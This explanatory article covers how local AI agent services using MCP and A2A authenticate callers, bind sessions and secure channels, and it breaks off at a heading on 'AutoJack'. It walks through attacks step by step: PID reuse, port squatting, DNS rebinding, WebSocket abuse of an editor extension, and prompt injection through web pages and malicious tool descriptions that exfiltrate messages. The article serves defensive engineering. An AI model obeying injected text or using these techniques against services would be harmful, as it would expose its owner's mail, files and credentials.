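# How AI agents and local agent services authenticate callers, bind sessions and secure channels

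## The parties on one machine and what each must prove

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The tools are usually separate programs. Some run on distant servers, and many, called local agent services, run on the agent's own machine, where they read files, send mail or control other devices. Each request reaches a local agent service as a short message that almost any program on the machine could have written, so the service must decide whether to act on it. To make that decision, it relies on authenticating callers, binding sessions and securing channels.

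Many such services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to call tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software development kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of revision 2026-07-28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That revision changed how requests relate to one another, so a statement about MCP security is often true of one revision but not the next.

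### A laptop with two agents

In this example, a laptop's owner runs two agents. A coding agent edits and tests software, and a browsing agent reads web pages and fills in forms. A file service gives the coding agent access to one project folder. A mail service holds the owner's login at a mail provider and uses it to search and send mail for both agents. The owner also keeps an ordinary web browser open, which does not interact with the agents. A housemate has a second account on the same laptop.

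The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Architecture* (2026), revision 2026-07-28, calls the agent application the host. The host keeps the conversation, coordinates the model and handles the owner's consent. It contains clients, each connected to exactly one server, which is MCP's term for a program that offers tools. The coding agent therefore contains two clients, one for files and one for mail. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers, so a file can get from the project folder into an email only through the host.

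The two services connect differently. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* of transports (2026), in the same revision, lists two standard ones, stdio and Streamable HTTP. With stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess and they exchange lines of text over the server's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server accepts web requests at an address. On this laptop, the coding agent launches the file service and communicates with it over stdio. The mail service runs all day and listens on loopback (also called localhost), the network interface that programs on one machine use to reach each other, usually at 127.0.0.1.

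The owner might add a gateway, a long-running service that accepts connections and passes commands to an agent, a model or other devices. The owner could then start the coding agent on a job by sending a message from a phone. The coding agent might also hand part of a job to an agent on somebody else's machine through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes how an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent then sends it a task and follows the task's progress without seeing its tools, memory or model.

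### One tool call and the credentials along its path

Suppose the owner asks the coding agent to mail a test report to a colleague. The client for the mail service has already sent a `tools/list` request and received each tool's name, description and parameters, which the host has added to the model's context. The model then outputs a tool's name, such as `send_mail`, and its arguments, without opening a connection or needing a password.

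The host can still stop the call. In revision 2026-07-28, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the owner the inputs before sending them. If the call goes ahead, the client sends a `tools/call` request over loopback with the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version and the features the client supports. The mail service checks the request, logs in to the mail provider, sends the message and returns a result. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model writes its reply to the owner.

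That path uses two credentials. The client presents a bearer token to the mail service, a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?*, a guide to revision 2025-11-25, compares such a token to a car key. The mail service then uses its own credential, the owner's login, with the mail provider, because MCP prohibits it from forwarding the client's token.

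The file service works without a login because its client started it. Under MCP, a server that uses stdio should get any credentials it needs from its environment, such as an API key in an environment variable. The operating system lets the service access files because it runs under the owner's account. Unless something else restricts it, only its own code keeps it inside the project folder.

| Process | What it holds | What that opens |
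|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Its token for the mail service | The mail tools the service allows it |
| Browsing agent | Its own token for the mail service | The mail tools the service allows it |
| File service | The rights of the owner's account | Any file the owner can open |
| Mail service | The owner's login at the mail provider | The whole mailbox |
| Web browser | Login cookies for websites | The owner's accounts on those sites |

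### Authentication, authorization, session and channel

Authentication establishes who is calling. The mail service authenticates its caller when it checks a token and concludes that the request came from the coding agent. Authorization then determines what that caller may do, for instance send mail but not delete it. Revision 2026-07-28 lets a server vary its list of tools with the authorization on the request, so the browsing agent might never see a `delete_mail` tool. One token often serves both purposes, which makes them easy to confuse. If another program presents a copy of the token, the service still grants access to the mailbox but misidentifies the caller.

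A session is a series of requests that a service treats as belonging together. If mailing the report takes three calls (create a draft, attach the file, send), something has to connect them. Revision 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol could do this with a session ID. The protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) shows the older sequence, in which the client sent an `initialize` request, the server answered with a session ID, and every later request carried that ID. Revision 2026-07-28 removed the `initialize` exchange and the session ID. A mail service that keeps drafts now returns a state handle, an identifier such as `draft_81c`, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in the next call.

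The channel is the path that carries the messages: the pipe to the file service, the loopback connection to the mail service, and the encrypted connection from there to the mail provider. A channel differs from a session. Revision 2026-07-28 warns servers not to treat an open connection as a conversation, because a client may send unrelated requests over it. A secure channel can also lead to an impostor, because encryption keeps others from reading the messages but does not by itself identify the program that receives them.

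### Four questions for every request

1. Who is calling? An MCP request may state the client's name and version, but the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the base protocol warns, in revision 2026-07-28, that the sender reports these itself and nothing verifies them. Any program can call itself the coding agent. A token would be better evidence, yet many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely, according to the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote when revision 2025-11-25 was current. Nor do agents from different makers share one way of identifying themselves. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, found that authentication in agent frameworks was often specific to a platform or configured by hand.

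2. Is this the real service? The coding agent is about to give a token and a report to whatever program is listening at a certain port. If the mail service has crashed, another program may have taken the port, and the name in a server's reply is as unverified as the client's. Between machines, the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts both MCP and A2A, relays a case from the security firm Palo Alto Networks in which a fake agent card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. An early version of the A2A specification advises clients to check the server's TLS certificate, which ties an encrypted connection to a domain name. That check alone would not expose the fake card, because an attacker can hold a perfectly valid certificate for the substituted address.

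3. Which task does the request belong to? The coding agent may be fixing a bug in one conversation and sorting invoices in another, with the same client and the same token serving both. Revision 2026-07-28 tells servers to expect this mixture. The token identifies the agent and leaves open which job the agent is doing. Handles raise a related problem, since a caller might present one that belongs to somebody else. The specification's advice for servers that authenticate callers is to treat a handle as "a name, not a capability" and to check on every call whether this caller may use it.

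4. Who can read or alter the messages? MCP leaves encryption to the layer beneath it. As the NSA points out, the protocol cannot verify that encryption is in place and has no integrity check of its own. Unencrypted traffic on loopback stays inside the laptop, where capturing it normally takes administrator rights. The same traffic on an office network would be exposed to far more machines.

### Adversaries, from the most distant to the closest

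A remote website has the least access of any party. Its code runs inside a browser tab and cannot open the owner's files, but it can make the browser send requests to loopback addresses. Revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore requires HTTP servers to check the Origin header, the field in which a browser identifies the website whose code is making a request.

File permissions should keep a process under the housemate's account from accessing the owner's stored tokens, and that process isn't connected to the pipe between the coding agent and the file service. But all accounts on the laptop share the loopback interface, so the process can connect to the mail service's port as easily as the coding agent can. Only a check by the mail service will block it.

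The next party is another process run by the same user, such as a malicious package that the coding agent installed while running tests. It has the user's rights, so unless the operating system or a sandbox restricts it, it can read the files where the agents keep their tokens and present a token that passes every check. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that its software kits do not defend a stdio client and server against each other, since a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". That limit is defensible for a protocol, but it leaves isolation to whoever installs the service.

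Another agent is harder to shut out because it may have a legitimate reason to use the service. The browsing agent holds a valid token and shares the mail service with the coding agent. Even without malicious intent, it could use the wrong handle and attach a private file to the wrong draft. The mail service therefore has to distinguish between two authorized callers acting for the same owner.

The closest adversary writes text that a legitimate agent reads and obeys, and runs no process of its own. The agent then sends the resulting request with the right token over an intact channel. Stronger authentication would only confirm, correctly, that the request came from the coding agent.

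### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The mail service could easily become one. Suppose the owner lets the browsing agent read only newsletters. If the agent asks for a bank statement and the mail service fetches it without checking the agent's permissions, the mail provider receives only a valid login from the mail service and hands the statement over. *Why MCP security is different* attributes the problem to the fact that MCP requests do not inherently identify the user who started them. Over HTTP, a token can supply the user's identity. But that would not help much on this laptop, because both agents belong to the same person. The mail service needs to identify the agent, and preferably the task.

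### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as instructions. A web page might contain hidden instructions for any AI model to forward the owner's latest mail to a certain address. The browsing agent fetches the page as data, but the model receives the page and the owner's request together as text and may act on either. Tool descriptions can carry such instructions too. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected one MCP client to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the client to expose WhatsApp messages without notifying the user. The server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use, so a review at installation would have missed the attack. The attack did not require stealing the WhatsApp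 server's credentials, because the client already had access to the messages. The NSA advises treating the output of every tool as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool has passed earlier vetting.

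## Pipes, local sockets and identity vouched for by the operating system

The coding agent can call the file service without a password because the operating system connects the two programs directly. The operating system also records which account every process runs under and, in some cases, who signed the program. A local agent service and its client can each use this information to check the other.

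### How a stdio server starts

The coding agent's configuration contains a command to start the file service. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), revision 2026-07-28, describes the exchange that follows when the agent starts.

1. The client starts the command as a child process. The two programs share pipes, one-way channels inside the kernel. The child inherits one end of each pipe as its standard input or output, and the client keeps the other.
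2. The client writes requests to the server's standard input, one JSON message per line. The server writes its replies to standard output and may write logs to a third stream, standard error.
3. Messages have no headers, and all replies share one pipe, so the client matches them to requests by number.
4. To finish, the client closes the server's standard input, waits for it to exit, and kills it if it doesn't. If the server crashes, the client should start a new one and can send the lost requests again.

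Connecting through an anonymous pipe involves no login, and the pipe has no port or path that another program could look up and connect to. *Man-in-the-Machine* (Bui, Rao and colleagues, 2018), a USENIX Security paper on attacks between users of one computer, counts anonymous pipes among the safe methods of communication between processes. One process creates both ends at the same time, so an untrusted process has no chance to get in between. The Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (revision 2025-11-25) says clients should support stdio whenever possible.

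### What the pipe proves

A pipe guarantees that the client is communicating with the process it started and that the server's incoming messages arrive through a channel its parent set up, but not that either program is trustworthy. If someone adds a malicious command to the agent's configuration, the client will run it and communicate with the resulting process as usual. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, which accompanies the draft specification, therefore requires any client with one-click installation to show the owner the exact, untruncated command and wait for approval. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox, because the server otherwise has the client's privileges.

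The security policy of the Model Context Protocol says that stdio "is not a sandbox". The software kits also don't protect a server from its client, since a malicious client fully controls the process it started. The maintainers treat reports that one side can crash or hang the other as ordinary bugs, but they accept sandbox escapes as vulnerabilities. On the laptop, the pipe keeps the housemate out but does not confine the file service to the project folder.

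A pipe is protected mainly from other accounts. On Linux, another process run by the same user can normally reopen the pipe through `/proc`, which lists each process's open files, and write to it.

The pipe also protects only the first hop. Web browsers have a similar arrangement called native messaging, in which the browser starts a helper program as a child process and relays messages between it and an extension. Bui and colleagues found that the password manager Password Boss used native messaging on Windows, but the helper forwarded everything to the main application, which was already running as a separate process. This second channel used plain text and had no authentication, so any user with an account on the machine could intercept the messages. An MCP server that the client launches over stdio and that only relays requests to a long-running service has the same weakness unless the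 second hop is also protected.

### Unix domain sockets and peer credentials

Each client that uses stdio launches its own copy of the server. The mail service, however, runs all day and serves two agents, so it needs an address. On Linux and macOS, it can create a Unix domain socket at a path such as `/run/user/1000/mail.sock`, and clients connect to that path instead of a port. According to revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol, the stdio message format works unchanged over such a socket. Only the parts that concern the child process, such as launch and shutdown, need replacing.

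File permissions provide the first check. On Linux, a process needs write permission on the socket file to connect, and permission to pass through the directories above it. If only the owner's account can enter the directory, the housemate's process gets an error before it can send anything. Loopback ports and Linux's "abstract" sockets, whose names exist outside the file system, have no such permissions.

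Once a client has connected, the service can ask the kernel about it. On Linux, the `SO_PEERCRED` socket option returns the client's process ID (PID), user ID and group ID. The kernel supplies these values, whereas the client supplies its own name in an MCP request.

However, a listening program receives the credentials its peer had when connecting, according to Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)*, the manual page for a related function. Those credentials stay the same even if the peer later passes the open socket to another process. Linux can also attach credentials to individual messages. According to another Arch Linux manual page, a service that turns on `SO_PASSCRED` receives the sender's PID, user ID and group ID with each message. The kernel rejects values that an ordinary sender isn't allowed to claim.

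Operating systems differ in what they report about the process at the other end of a local socket. Rust library documentation on docs.rs lists a process ID, user and group for Linux, but only a user and group memberships for macOS. According to Apple's manual, clients and servers can use the macOS option, `LOCAL_PEERCRED`, to verify each other.

### Why a process number is weak evidence

The user ID is enough to turn the housemate away. It won't separate the coding agent from the browsing agent, so a developer might look up the PID to see which program is calling. The documentation on docs.rs warns that a PID is "almost impossible to use correctly", because the caller may have exited and the system may have reused its number. An attack could go like this:

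1. A malicious program running as process 4812 connects to the mail service and sends a request. The kernel records 4812 as the peer.
2. The program exits before the service checks the number. Its request is still waiting in the socket.
3. The attacker starts and ends processes until 4812 becomes available again, and arranges for the genuine coding agent to start under that number.
4. The service looks up 4812, finds the coding agent's program file and carries out the request.

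The attacker can even collect the reply, by passing the socket to a second process before the first one exits.

A process handle closes the gap in step 3 because it always refers to the same process, even if that process exits and its PID is reused. Linux calls these handles pidfds, and since Linux 6.5 a service can get one for a connected peer through `SO_PEERPIDFD`. The service gets the handle, looks up the program by its PID, and then uses the handle to check that the original process is still running. If it is, no other process can have taken the PID since. macOS handles reuse with an audit token, which includes a version counter alongside the PID. On Windows, an open handle prevents reuse of the PID, but if a service gets the PID before opening the handle, the PID can be reused in the short gap between the two steps.

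Handles solve only some of the problems with PIDs. A Linux process can connect to the service and then replace its own program with another, keeping its PID, its open socket and a valid handle. It can also pass the socket to another process. The handle reliably identifies the process that connected, but that process may no longer be running the program that wrote the request.

### Named pipes, package identity and code signatures

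On Windows, the usual counterpart of a Unix socket is a named pipe. All named pipes share one namespace, in which any user can create a name that isn't taken. The process that creates the first instance of a pipe sets its access control list, which determines who can connect or add more instances.

Bui and colleagues report that, by default, everyone can read from a named pipe, but only its creator and administrators have full access. Developers often loosened these permissions. MySQL, for example, gave everyone full access in its named-pipe mode. An attacker could therefore create another instance of the pipe, wait for a client to connect to it, and relay the traffic to the real database while reading or changing it. Developers can guard against this by restricting who can access the pipe and setting a flag that makes creation fail if the pipe's name already exists.

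The process at either end of a named pipe can also get the other's process ID and login session from Windows, then use the ID to find the user and the program file. The file's path alone is poor evidence of identity if an attacker can replace the file. A code signature is better because it ties the program to a publisher. Windows can also confirm an application's package identity, which comes from Microsoft's MSIX package format. On macOS, a service can pass the caller's audit token to the code-signing system and require a particular developer's signature.

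In 2018, the password manager Dashlane's desktop application accepted a connection only from a browser that was on its list, was signed by a listed publisher and ran under the same user as the application. These checks prevented Bui and colleagues from impersonating the browser.

However, they warn against relying on the signature alone, because an attacker can run the genuine browser and script it. That problem is probably worse for AI agents, which exist to carry out instructions. A malicious process with the owner's rights could start a correctly signed coding agent and tell it what to do. Many agents and MCP servers are also scripts that run under Node.js or Python, so a signature check on the process identifies only the interpreter.

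### Whether the client has reached the real service

Dashlane's checks worked in one direction only, because its browser extension had no access to the operating system's functions and could not check which program it had reached. Bui and colleagues took port 11456 before Dashlane started, and the real application moved to another port without notifying the user. The extension connected to the attacker's program instead. It encrypted its messages with keys derived from a constant in its code, so the attacker could read the pages the victim visited and collect the passwords the victim typed.

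The attacker in their study has an ordinary or guest account on the victim's computer and leaves a process running in the background without administrator rights. They found weaknesses in 13 products, including six password managers, and reported them to the vendors. The individual flaws are no longer current, but any process may still listen on a free port numbered 1024 or higher, which is what made the port attacks possible.

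An impostor service can also steal the credentials it needs to impersonate a client. The Sticky Password extension sent an access key in its first message. An attacker listening on port 10011 could record the key, release the port, wait for the user to restart the real application, and then connect with the key to retrieve every password. An impostor mail service could steal the coding agent's bearer token in the same way.

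Keybase, a messaging application, had a background process that created a named pipe with restricted access and the first-instance flag, so nobody could add a second instance of the pipe. But an attacker could start a modified copy of the process first. The genuine process then failed silently, and the user logged in to the copy. Only the client could have detected the copy, by checking the server it had connected to.

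A Unix socket has the same problem if its path is in a directory where any account can create files, such as `/tmp`. The housemate could create `/tmp/mail.sock` before the mail service starts. Putting the socket in a directory that only the owner's account can write to prevents this. The client can also check the server's user ID and disconnect before sending a token if the ID is wrong. However, the client receives the credentials of the process that called `listen`, so if a service manager opens the socket and starts the service on demand, the client gets the manager's credentials, not the service's.

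None of this stops a malicious program that runs as the owner. It can delete the socket file and put its own in the same place, and the user ID will match.

### Windows as the intermediary

Few developers would write all these checks correctly, so Microsoft plans to move many of them into the operating system. In May 2025, its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* announced that a trusted Windows proxy would carry all traffic between MCP clients and servers. Users would have to approve each pairing of a client with a tool. Servers would need a code signature, a package identity and a declaration of the privileges they require. To guard against attacks like the WhatsApp demonstration, servers could not change their tool definitions while running.

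A public preview followed in November. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), the proxy verifies the client, enforces permissions and logs every interaction, and the whole feature is off until the user enables it. Microsoft published little about how the proxy identifies a client. Origin's *ODR* (2026), a reverse-engineering study named after the Windows On-Device Registry of MCP servers, reconstructed the process from a preview version:

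1. The registry's entry for a server contains a command that starts `odr.exe`, the proxy. An agent that looks up the server therefore launches the proxy instead, over ordinary stdio.
2. The proxy examines its parent processes to find the client. It has a fixed list of programs that don't qualify: Command Prompt, PowerShell, Explorer and WinLogon.
3. It reads the client's certificate, its product and company names and, if it has one, its package identity.
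4. A system service looks up whether this user has allowed this client to use this server, and otherwise asks the user. It stores the answers in a database that only the system account can open.
5. The server runs under a separate user account, and the proxy passes messages between it and the client.

The proxy identifies a client by the processes that launched it. When Origin launched the proxy from a debugger, Windows prompted the user to decide whether the debugger could use the server. Two agents that run as extensions inside one code editor would therefore probably share the editor's identity. The consent records that Origin found apply to a whole server, although the 2025 plan was to require approval for each tool, and Windows stops showing the prompt once the user picks "always allow".

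The separate account does limit what a malicious server can reach. According to Microsoft's containment documentation, such a server can use the internet but has no direct access to the user's files, credentials or open windows. However, if one server asks for the user's files and the user agrees, the permission goes to the host application, and every other server that application uses gets it too, including any the user would never have trusted with those files.

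According to Microsoft's registration guide, servers without package identity do not appear in the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". But Origin points out that servers don't have to register. An agent can still launch an unregistered server directly over stdio, with the owner's full rights and no proxy in between.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, which confine an agent in one of several ways. Process isolation keeps the agent in the user's environment but restricts its access to files and network domains. GitHub's command-line coding agent uses process isolation for the code its model generates. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows session and account, and Windows attributes everything the agent does to that account. By October, the containers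 had become generally available, according to Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026).

Session isolation is the much more useful of the two for a service trying to identify its caller, because the agent has a different account from its owner. Most coding agents don't use it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, where Windows can tag its processes and tokens. It also says that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, "will help distinguish" the agent's actions from a person's.

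### Two programs of one user

Suppose the laptop runs Linux and both agents connect to the mail service's Unix socket. The kernel reports user 1000 and group 1000 for both, with process ID 4812 for the coding agent and 5077 for the browsing agent. The process IDs change every time the agents start, so the service can't keep a list of them. If it looks up the program files, it may find `/usr/bin/node` for both agents. A malicious package that the coding agent installed would look the same.

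The kernel is working as designed. Traditional permissions protect users from one another, on the assumption that a program acts for whoever started it. Bui and colleagues observed in 2018 that desktop applications offered little resistance to attacks between programs run by the same user, but left such attacks to later work.

The most direct remedy is to run each agent under a separate account, which doesn't require Windows. If the owner creates a Linux account for each agent, the mail service receives a different user ID for each one, and neither agent can change its ID. This is less convenient because the owner must grant each account access to the files and programs it needs. A malicious package that the coding agent installs would still run under that agent's account, so the mail service couldn't distinguish the package from the agent.

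The table assumes that each mechanism is set up correctly, with checks at both ends where possible. It has no row for remote websites because code in a web page cannot open pipes or Unix sockets. Such code can reach loopback ports, which need separate defences.

| Mechanism | Housemate's process | Malicious process of the owner's | Second authorized agent | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stdio pipe | Cannot connect | Can start its own copy of the server, and on Linux often reopen the pipe | Starts its own copy | Gets through |
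| Unix socket or named pipe limited to the owner's account | Blocked | Gets through | Looks the same as the first | Gets through |
| Signature or package check, plus a user check | Blocked | Must act through an approved program | Distinct if its program has its own signature or package | Gets through |
| Windows proxy with a contained server | Cannot use the owner's consents | Causes a prompt, unless it acts through an approved client | Has its own consents if Windows sees a separate client | Gets through, but the server reaches only permitted files |
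| Separate account for each agent | Blocked | Blocked unless it runs under an agent's account | Distinct | Gets through, within that agent's permissions |

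## Why a localhost address does not identify the caller

On loopback, the mail service receives every connection from the same address, 127.0.0.1, whether an agent, the housemate's program or the owner's web browser opened it. The browser is the most exposed because it runs code from every website the owner opens. If the mail service trusts every connection from this machine, a stranger's web page may be able to send mail.

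### What listening on 127.0.0.1 prevents

When a program opens a port, it chooses the addresses at which it accepts connections. If it chooses 0.0.0.0, it accepts them on every network interface, so another computer on the same Wi-Fi network can connect. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) mentions NeighborJack, a vulnerability in MCP servers that listened this way. If the program chooses 127.0.0.1, it accepts only connections that start on its own machine. This blocks other computers but not a browser tab on the same machine, because the tab's connections also start there.

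A browser's same-origin policy mainly stops a page from reading replies from another origin. An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port, so `https://news.example` and a mail service at `http://127.0.0.1:8765` have different origins. A page can still send some requests to other origins, such as form submissions. For others, including a POST request labelled as JSON, the browser first sends a "preflight" request, then sends the actual request only if the server's reply permits the page's origin.

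MCP over HTTP uses JSON POST requests, so the preflight normally stops a page at `news.example` from calling the mail service's tools. The service loses this protection if it approves every preflight or accepts JSON labelled as plain text. An attacker can also avoid the preflight by using a WebSocket or DNS rebinding.

### WebSockets

A WebSocket is a connection that begins as an HTTP request and then stays open for messages in both directions. Browsers send no preflight for it and don't apply the same-origin policy to the reply, so any page can try to open a WebSocket to `ws://127.0.0.1:8765`, send messages and read the answers. The browser adds an Origin header to the opening request, and the page's script can't change it. The server has to read that header and refuse connections from origins it doesn't allow.

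The MCP specification has never included WebSockets, but developers have sent MCP messages over them. The editor extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this.

### The Claude Code editor extensions

Claude Code can run in a terminal while its extension runs inside a code editor. The extension is an MCP server that lets the agent, for example, see what the user has selected or display a proposed change. Before June 2025, the extension accepted WebSocket connections on a loopback port without authenticating the caller or rejecting foreign origins. This flaw, CVE-2025-52882, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

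The extension used a different port each time, but a web page could search for the right one. Datadog Security Labs describes a script that tries one port after another until the extension responds, then lists its tools and calls them. The victim only has to visit the page, and the script could also run from an advertisement on a legitimate site. In the demonstration, a remote page read a file from the researchers' machine.

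What an attacker could reach depended on the editor, according to OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities:

- In Visual Studio Code and editors derived from it, such as Cursor and Windsurf, a page could read any file, list the open files, and receive the user's selections and the editor's error reports. It could also run code if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. Versions 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 of the extension had the flaw.
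- In JetBrains editors, such as IntelliJ and PyCharm, a page could receive the user's selections, a list of open files and a list of syntax errors. Versions 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 of the beta plugin had the flaw.

Anthropic released the fix on 13 June 2025 and published the advisory ten days later. Datadog Security Labs unpacked the new version and found that the extension now required a token, which it stored in a local file for the terminal program to read. Also on 13 June, Anthropic fixed a more severe flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, that had let web pages run programs on a developer's machine.

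Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in VS Code* describes the current design. Each time the extension starts, it picks a random port between 10000 and 65535, generates a new token and writes it to a lock file that only the user's account can read. The terminal program sends the token in the `X-Claude-Code-Ide-Authorization` header. A web page can't read the lock file, and the browser's WebSocket interface doesn't let scripts add such a header. A random token is also too long to guess, whereas attacks on the OpenClaw gateway later showed that some passwords can be guessed.

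The token keeps out websites and also the housemate's programs, which an Origin check would not stop. Like other stored tokens, it can be read by a malicious package running under the owner's account. Anthropic leaves the connection unencrypted on the related grounds that any process able to capture loopback traffic could also read the token from the file. That is a good argument about eavesdropping but not about impostors, because the terminal program still has no certificate by which to recognise the extension.

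### DNS rebinding, step by step

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as `news.example` into network addresses. Whoever owns a name controls the answers, and may point it at any address, including 127.0.0.1. DNS rebinding exploits the fact that an origin contains a name but no address. Suppose the mail service listens at 127.0.0.1, port 8765, uses plain HTTP and requires no token:

1. The owner opens `http://rebind.example:8765/`, perhaps through a link. The attacker's DNS server answers that `rebind.example` is at 203.0.113.7, the attacker's web server, and marks the answer as valid for only a few seconds.
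2. The browser loads the page from 203.0.113.7. The page's origin is now `http://rebind.example:8765`.
3. The attacker changes the DNS answer to 127.0.0.1. The page's script waits until the browser discards the old address.
4. The script sends a request to `http://rebind.example:8765/mcp`. The browser looks up the name again, gets 127.0.0.1 and connects to the mail service.
5. The scheme, name and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the mail service as part of the attacker's website. It sends JSON without a preflight and lets the script read every reply. The script can list the tools, search the mailbox and send the results to the attacker.

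The attacker chose port 8765 in step 1 to match the mail service's, because the port is part of the origin. TLS would stop the attack at step 5, since the service would have no valid certificate for `rebind.example`, but loopback services often use plain HTTP.

### What the Host and Origin checks compare

Each HTTP request has a Host header with the name and port the client is trying to reach. After rebinding, the browser still sends `rebind.example:8765`, even though the connection goes to 127.0.0.1. A Host check compares this header with the names the service accepts, usually `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and the IPv6 equivalent `[::1]`. The legitimate client uses one of those names, so the check can reject everything else.

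An Origin check looks at where the calling code came from. According to *server/middleware/originValidation*, a reference page for version 2 of the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) TypeScript SDK, the check extracts the host name from the Origin header and looks for it in a list of allowed hosts, ignoring the port. It rejects any value it can't parse, including `null`, which browsers send for pages without a usable origin. A request with no Origin header passes, because MCP clients other than browsers don't send one.

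The table applies both checks to requests for the mail service.

| Who sends the request | Host header | Origin header | Host check | Origin check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page at `news.example`, over a WebSocket | `127.0.0.1:8765` | `https://news.example` | Passes | Rejected |
| Page after DNS rebinding, POST request | `rebind.example:8765` | `http://rebind.example:8765` | Rejected | Rejected |
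| Page after DNS rebinding, GET request | `rebind.example:8765` | None | Rejected | Passes |
| Page that another local program serves on port 3000 | `127.0.0.1:8765` | `http://localhost:3000` | Passes | Passes |
| Coding agent | `127.0.0.1:8765` | None | Passes | Passes |
| Housemate's program | `127.0.0.1:8765` | None, or any value | Passes | Passes |

A service needs both checks, because each misses requests that the other stops. The Host check can't detect a page that connects directly to 127.0.0.1. The Origin check misses a GET request after rebinding, because browsers normally leave out the Origin header when a page sends a GET request to what looks like its own site. That case mattered more in older revisions of MCP, where clients could open a stream of messages with GET, than in revision 2026-07-28, which accepts only POST.

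The mail service cannot distinguish between the callers in the last two rows. Rejecting requests without an Origin header would lock out the coding agent, but the housemate's program could add `Origin: http://localhost` and pass the check. Because the header is reliable only when a browser writes it, passing the check does not identify which local program is calling. To identify the program, the service needs a token or evidence from the operating system.

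### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, revision 2026-07-28, gives HTTP servers three rules with different force:

- They MUST validate the Origin header on all incoming connections. If the header is present and invalid, they MUST respond with the error 403 Forbidden.
- When running locally, they SHOULD listen only on 127.0.0.1 and not on every interface.
- They SHOULD authenticate all connections.

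Only one of the three rules, the one about browsers, is a MUST, which in specifications is an absolute requirement. The other two are SHOULDs, which allow exceptions for good reasons. A server could therefore validate Origin, accept any local program without a token and still comply if its developer had a good reason to omit authentication. The rules also don't mention the Host header, although they cite DNS rebinding as the danger. For POST requests, the Origin check is enough to stop DNS rebinding.

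Without protocol-level sessions, an attacker who gets past these checks can call a tool with a single request.

### How the libraries caught up

Most developers use a library to handle Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages instead of writing these checks themselves, so their servers inherit the library's defaults. Revision 2025-06-18 of the protocol already required servers to validate the Origin header, but official libraries left their protection off by default, or had none, for months afterwards.

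The official TypeScript kit's protection against DNS rebinding used to be off by default. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (December 2025) lists that default as a vulnerability in versions before 1.24.0. According to GitLab, the kit's function for creating a web application now turns on the protection when the server listens on localhost. Developers who set up the application by hand must still add the Host check.

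The official Go kit had the same weak default until version 1.4.0, according to *CVE-2026-34742* (April 2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* reports that the official Rust kit's HTTP server did not validate the Host header at all before version 1.4.0. Mondoo adds that MCP servers often give access to files, shells or a browser with the user's own rights, so an attacker could run arbitrary code.

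mcp-go, a popular unofficial MCP library for Go maintained by a group called mark3labs, had a flaw that became public on 27 August 2026 as CVE-2026-81092. VulnCheck's *mcp-go before 0.56.0 Missing Host Header Validation Enables DNS Rebinding* (2026) reports that both of the library's HTTP transports answered any request that arrived over loopback, whatever name its Host header contained. The older transport, which uses server-sent events, also allowed every origin by default. An attacker could point a web page's domain name at 127.0.0.1, and the page could then call tools and read data that the developer had meant only for local software.

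Avishai Gonen of Pluto Security found the flaw. Version 0.56.0 was the first to reject requests on loopback whose Host header contains anything other than a loopback name, and it does so on both transports. VulnCheck scored the flaw 7.6 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

Updating a library doesn't always turn the protection on. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81100* (2026) describes a server for GitHub, tiger-gh-mcp-server, whose developers had never enabled their library's list of permitted hosts. They had to enable it in their own code, because upgrading the library would not have done so.

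The official Python kit has a similar problem. Its already deprecated WebSocket transport accepted connections without checking either header. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) explains that version 1.28.1 added the checks but left them off unless the developer supplied settings. Version 2 removed the transport. For Streamable HTTP, the kit's FastMCP interface turns on the protection automatically when a server listens on localhost.

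Maintainers keep such defaults because a server that people reach under a company's own host name would stop working if the library suddenly accepted only `localhost`. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes a server that gained an option to restrict hosts in version 0.25.0. To avoid breaking existing installations, it still allows all hosts unless the user changes the setting, but it prints a warning at startup. The newer official defaults handle this better because they apply the restriction only when the server listens on localhost, where a foreign host name almost always indicates a problem.

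### AutoJack

Host and Origin checks are designed for hostile web code that runs in the owner's browser. An agent may have its own browser, which opens pages the owner never sees.

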